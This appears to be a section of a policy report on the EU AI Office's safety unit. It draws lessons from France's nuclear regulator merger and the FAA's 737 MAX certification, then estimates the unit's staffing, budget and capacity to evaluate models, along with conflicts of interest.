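Until the end of 2024, France divided nuclear safety work between two bodies. The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety, with roughly 1,700 staff, did research and assessed whether reactors were safe, while the much smaller Nuclear Safety Authority made the decisions. A law of May 2024 merged them into one authority, known by its French initials ASNR, from 1 January 2025.

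The government wanted to build at least six large reactors and run the existing ones for longer. It argued that a single body would pool scarce specialists and move faster from an expert opinion to a decision. The arguments for the EU's safety unit are similar.

Parliament eventually approved the merger, but the National Assembly rejected a first attempt in 2023 after protests by the institute's staff. Opponents warned that a reorganisation would disrupt safety work just as the workload grew. They also valued the institute's published opinions, because anyone could see when the authority departed from its experts' advice. If the institute called for a stronger cooling system and the authority accepted a weaker one, journalists could ask why. In a merged body, managers might settle the disagreement before anyone outside heard of it.

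The law partly addresses this objection. For cases that the authority's commissioners decide, it distinguishes the staff who carry out the expert assessment from those who prepare the decision, but it leaves much of the detail to internal rules.

The early results don't settle the argument. The merged authority has continued to handle large cases, and in mid-2025 it set conditions for running France's twenty 1,300-megawatt reactors beyond 40 years. But most of the technical work on that decision preceded the merger, so the decision is weak evidence that the new structure works well. A better test would be to compare expert opinions on similar questions from before and after 2025 to see whether they have become milder.

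The comparison with AI has limits. France merged two experienced organisations, while the EU never had a separate institute to absorb. A French reactor cannot start without permission, so a slow regulator costs the operator money and the government has an incentive to speed it up. A company can release an AI model without approval, so a slow AI regulator is mainly a problem for the public. Nuclear experts also have decades of accepted methods and operating records, so they can often agree on what a test result means.

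The French separation of roles could still be useful in Brussels. Within a case team, the AI Office could let the technologists sign their own assessment before the lawyers start drafting. It could then publish that assessment when the case ends. The Commission could still disagree with the assessment, but it would have to do so publicly.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. Selected Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA used this system for the 737 MAX, an airliner with software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

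A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification and reported in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and was too little involved in checking it, to judge Boeing's proposals independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the relevant information was scattered across several documents. The panel thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had fully understood it.

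The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, also described how FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. So a regulator can employ people who understand a danger and still ignore them. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees doing certification work said they perceived undue pressure.

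A separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound in principle and that the agency should improve it, not abandon it. Congress largely took this approach in December 2020, when it required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf.

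AI auditing is fairly similar to aircraft certification in one respect. An auditor in Illinois or an embedded evaluator may do excellent work, but a regulator that relies on them needs to know enough to ask about what they left out. If a developer gives an agent new tools late in development, someone at the AI Office has to understand that the earlier safety tests may no longer apply, just as someone at the FAA should have understood that a stronger MCAS needed a new assessment.

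In other respects aviation is a poor comparison. Boeing's employees applied detailed rules, including a target that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. AI models have no equivalent target. Unlike Boeing's employees, an embedded evaluator cannot approve anything on a government's behalf, so a mistake by METR would not make a model legal. Aircraft designs also change slowly, while a developer can release an updated model to millions of users overnight.

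American aviation also has investigators outside the regulator who don't depend on voluntary access. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can demand evidence from airlines and manufacturers but cannot fine them or ground aircraft. It publishes its findings and recommendations, including those addressed to the FAA, which must respond publicly. The Board normally starts work after an accident, so an AI version would need the right to examine models beforehand. It could then check the regulator's tests as well as the company's.

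## Does the unit have the people and money for the job?

A safety unit can't make much use of its legal powers if it can't hire staff. The AI Office has grown since 2024, but more slowly than the Commission planned, and the safety unit had no head for its first eighteen months.

### The staffing record

In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. In December 2024 it had around 85 staff, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act. Voss complained that only about 30 of them worked on implementing the Act.

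By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and wanted to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but the following July it had 145.

| Date | Whole AI Office | Safety unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | not given | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer |
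| Around June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | Agence Europe |
| 28 July 2026 | not given | 36 | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Soares |

Virkkunen gave the figure of "over 40" in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, and a Commission official later gave 38. A few people may have left in between, or Virkkunen may have counted trainees or staff on loan from national governments. The official's figure is probably the best one to use because it is more recent.

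### The head of unit and the scientific adviser

The post of head of the safety unit was vacant from June 2024 until Bertuzzi reported Delescluse's appointment on 19 December 2025. In the meantime, independent experts finished the Code of Practice and the providers' duties took effect.

The unit did hire researchers during this time. The first was Jan Brauner, from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Transformer reported that Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. They could work without a permanent head, but a unit without one is presumably weaker when it competes with other parts of the Commission for posts and money.

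The Commission took even longer to find a Lead Scientific Adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and it announced Abate's appointment about twenty months later, as enforcement began. He is a professor of verification and control, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Researchers in this field try to show, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system will stay within set limits. Nobody can yet prove this for a large language model, but someone trained to ask exactly what a test shows should be useful to the safety unit.

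### What happened to the 38 extra posts?

On 30 July 2026 Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AP nevertheless reported the next day, in a story Fortune (2026) also carried, that the EU was "now expanding" the office with an additional 38 people. The safety unit also had 38 people at the time, but this is a coincidence.

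The extra posts come from the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office planned to add 53 staff, with the Commission expecting to move 15 from other work and hire 38. They would centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. The new posts are therefore mainly for supervising AI systems such as chatbots, and the safety unit may get few of them.

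The Commission wanted to pay for most of the posts from its Digital Europe programme. In September 2026 the member states in the Council proposed cutting that programme by 55 million euros (Council of the European Union, *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027*, 2026). The European Parliament's budget committee then voted to reverse all of the Council's cuts (European Parliamentary Research Service, *The European Union's budget for 2027*, 2026). The Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 11 November, and the Parliament adopted the budget later that month (The Brussels Times, *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*).

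It is unclear whether the final budget pays for all 38 posts. According to the Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026), the negotiators restored the Commission's original amounts for several similar budget lines, which cover the management of EU research programmes. If they did the same for Digital Europe, the budget probably covers the posts. Recruitment would still take months, and the Office has been responsible for the additional AI systems since August 2026.

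Growth after 2027 looks harder. The Commission wanted about 2,500 more staff across all its departments between 2028 and 2034, but nine governments objected, according to Antena 3's *Bruxelles-ul trebuie să strângă cureaua*. By October 2026, the latest budget proposal no longer included the posts, the Austrian newspaper Heute's *Milliarden gespart* reported. Negotiations continue, but if the posts aren't restored, the AI Office may have to take staff from other departments.

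### Why hiring is difficult

In 2025 the Office advertised salaries between 55,000 and 120,000 dollars, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that this would be good pay in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Under its pay scales, the Commission can do little to match such offers, while the British institute can pay more than the civil service normally does.

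The Commission also requires its staff to be EU citizens. An American in London who has tested models for five years could apply for many technical jobs at the British institute, but not for any at the AI Office. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission probably also has an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said Europe has few such experts, and many of them have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

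Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Uuk, whose organisation also funds Transformer's publisher. The Office hires many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts as contract agents. One call for contract agents closed on 27 March 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Extends AI Act Implementation Deadlines, Scales Enforcement Capacity*. EU staff rules normally limit these contracts to six years in total. A tester who joined in 2024 would have to leave or find a different kind of post by 2030, when their experience would be most useful to the unit.

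Unlike its competitors, the Office can offer a job with legal power over the developers. That has attracted people from Google and the British institute, but at least two members of the Office moved to the British institute in 2025.

### Money

The British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In 2025, Transformer compared the institute's initial £100 million with 46.5 million euros for the AI Office. The comparison is rough because these don't appear to be annual budgets and the AI Office also has to promote AI.

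Paying the staff costs little by the standards of the EU budget. The Commission's staffing plans for the Omnibus imply a cost of about 100,000 euros a year for each contract agent. At that rate, a team of 38 costs around 4 million euros a year and a team of 200 around 20 million. The 55 million euros that the Council wanted to cut from Digital Europe would pay 550 people for a year. The bigger obstacles are probably the limit on how many posts governments will accept and the shortage of suitable candidates.

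### How much work can the unit do?

There seem to be no public figures for how many staff-months the unit spends on an evaluation. A rough estimate is still possible with the following assumptions:

- There are ten providers of models with systemic risk, the middle of the range of 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters expected. The 27 companies that had signed the Code by mid-September 2025 are a poor guide, because not all of them make such models.
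- Each provider releases three new models a year, each with its own Model Report, and sends two updates of earlier reports. The unit therefore receives 30 reports and 20 updates.
- It takes one staff-month to read a new report properly and ask follow-up questions, and half a month for an update.
- Of the 38 people in the unit, 25 do technical work. After holidays, illness and training, each has ten working months a year, so the unit has 250 staff-months.
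- Incident reports, complaints, requests for information, testing protocols and international work take up 130 staff-months.
- One serious evaluation, of one model for one risk, takes 18 staff-months: six to design the tasks, eight to run the tests, and four to check the results and write them up.

The last assumption matters most. For comparison, Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 staff-months, to produce two reports. So 18 is plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

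Reading takes 30 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 40 staff-months. That leaves

250 − 40 − 130 = 80 staff-months,

which is enough for 80 ÷ 18, or about four, evaluations a year. With five providers the answer is between five and six, and with fifteen it is about three. If an evaluation takes 36 staff-months, the unit can complete only two.

The unit can therefore read everything it receives, but it can test very little. Testing each year's 30 new models for the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess would take 120 evaluations, and the unit could do fewer than six. The next table shows how large the unit would have to be to do more, if the share of technical staff stayed the same.

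| Aim for one year | Evaluations | Technical staff | Whole unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacity | about 4 | 25 | 38 |
| One risk for each of the ten providers | 10 | 35 | 53 |
| All four risks for the three leading developers | 12 | 39 | 59 |
| All four risks for all ten providers | 40 | 89 | 135 |

The estimate ignores differences in staff expertise. Splitting 25 technical staff equally among the four risks would put about six on each, but cybersecurity is particularly well represented in the unit. Perhaps only two or three people can judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and if one of them leaves, that work could stop for months. Emergencies also take up staff time. If the Commission needed 12 people for two months to prepare interim measures against one model, that would use more staff time than a whole evaluation.

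### Is the unit too small?

Voss wanted the safety and compliance units to have over 200 staff together by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 they had 72. He argued that the Office needs expertise on every systemic risk, the market and the law, and has to keep up with the technology. He pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

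On the assumptions above, Voss's number is roughly what the Office would need to test every provider for all four risks each year, though he didn't derive it from a workload. A safety unit of 135 and today's compliance unit of 34 would together have 169 people, and 40 evaluations a year would surely create more work for lawyers. Someone who thinks the Office should mostly check the companies' own tests can reasonably settle for fewer people.

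In September 2026, eight think tanks called for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* ("The EU AI Act has 36 officials", 2026), published by the Czech website AI Founders. It isn't clear which teams they meant. AI Founders predicted that with so few officials, enforcement would be selective and depend on complaints.

The main reply is that the unit can contract out some of the work. The technical-assistance tender is worth about 9 million euros, or 3 million a year over three years. If a specialist costs a contractor 150,000 euros a year, the tender pays for at most 20 specialists, and fewer in practice because it also covers software and workshops. If the contractors cut the unit's own work on an evaluation from 18 to 9 staff-months, the unit could complete about nine evaluations a year instead of four. Its staff would still have to check the contractors' results and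 defend them in court.

The scientific panel has 60 members but can contribute less labour than that number suggests. If each member worked ten days a year for the Office, the panel would provide 600 days, about as much as three full-time technical staff. The members' judgement on a disputed result may be more valuable than the hours they contribute. The Joint Research Centre can review benchmarks and methods, but it also works for other parts of the Commission.

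Shared testing with AI safety institutes would mainly save the unit time on design. If a foreign institute has already built a good set of mock company networks, the unit might need two staff-months to adapt them instead of six to build its own. The unit would still have to run the tests itself.

Another option is to follow Touzet's advice and concentrate on the leading developers. She told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, though that figure seems to leave out one of the two units. In the estimate, if contractors halve the unit's work on each evaluation, testing the three leading developers for all four risks takes about 28 technical staff, or a unit of 42, which is only slightly more than it has now.

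But the other seven providers would soon notice that nobody was testing them, and a model from the fifth-largest developer could still be dangerous. The Office could reserve one evaluation a year for a provider chosen at random from the seven. Each would then have a one-in-seven chance of being tested that year, which is low but might discourage a company from writing a careless Model Report.

The unit looks too small for the range of models and risks it covers, but large enough to make a difference if it chooses its cases well. A sensible next target would be about 60 people. A unit that size could test the leading developers thoroughly without relying on contractors to deliver everything on time, and the Office might be able to recruit that many.

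### Conflicts of interest

Like the Commission's outside experts, many good candidates for the unit have worked for a developer. A former engineer may still own shares in that company, have friends there, or be reluctant to say that safeguards she helped design are inadequate.

EU staff may not handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. A large authority can give the case to someone else, but a small unit has few people to spare. Suppose six people can evaluate a model's hacking skills, and two of them used to work for its provider and still own shares in it. If both step aside, the unit loses a third of the people who can do this evaluation. New staff would have to step aside less often if they sold such shares before they started.

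Fixed-term contracts also create a conflict of interest. A tester whose contract ends next year may hope for a job at the company whose model she is evaluating, and may write more gently even without an offer. EU rules require former staff to tell the Commission about new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job or attach conditions if the job conflicts with the Commission's interests. But if it used this power against every tester who wanted to return to industry, fewer people would join the unit. More permanent posts would reduce the temptation and keep experience in the unit.

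Contractors that also want work from developers can have divided loyalties too. A contractor could be tempted to exaggerate a danger if it hoped the Commission would pay for more research on it. Declarations of interest reveal some of these conflicts, but not whether a particular test was fair. The unit could check that by repeating a sample of each contractor's tests, without telling the contractor in advance which ones. Five checks a year, at two staff-months each, would take ten of the unit's 80 staff-months for evaluations.
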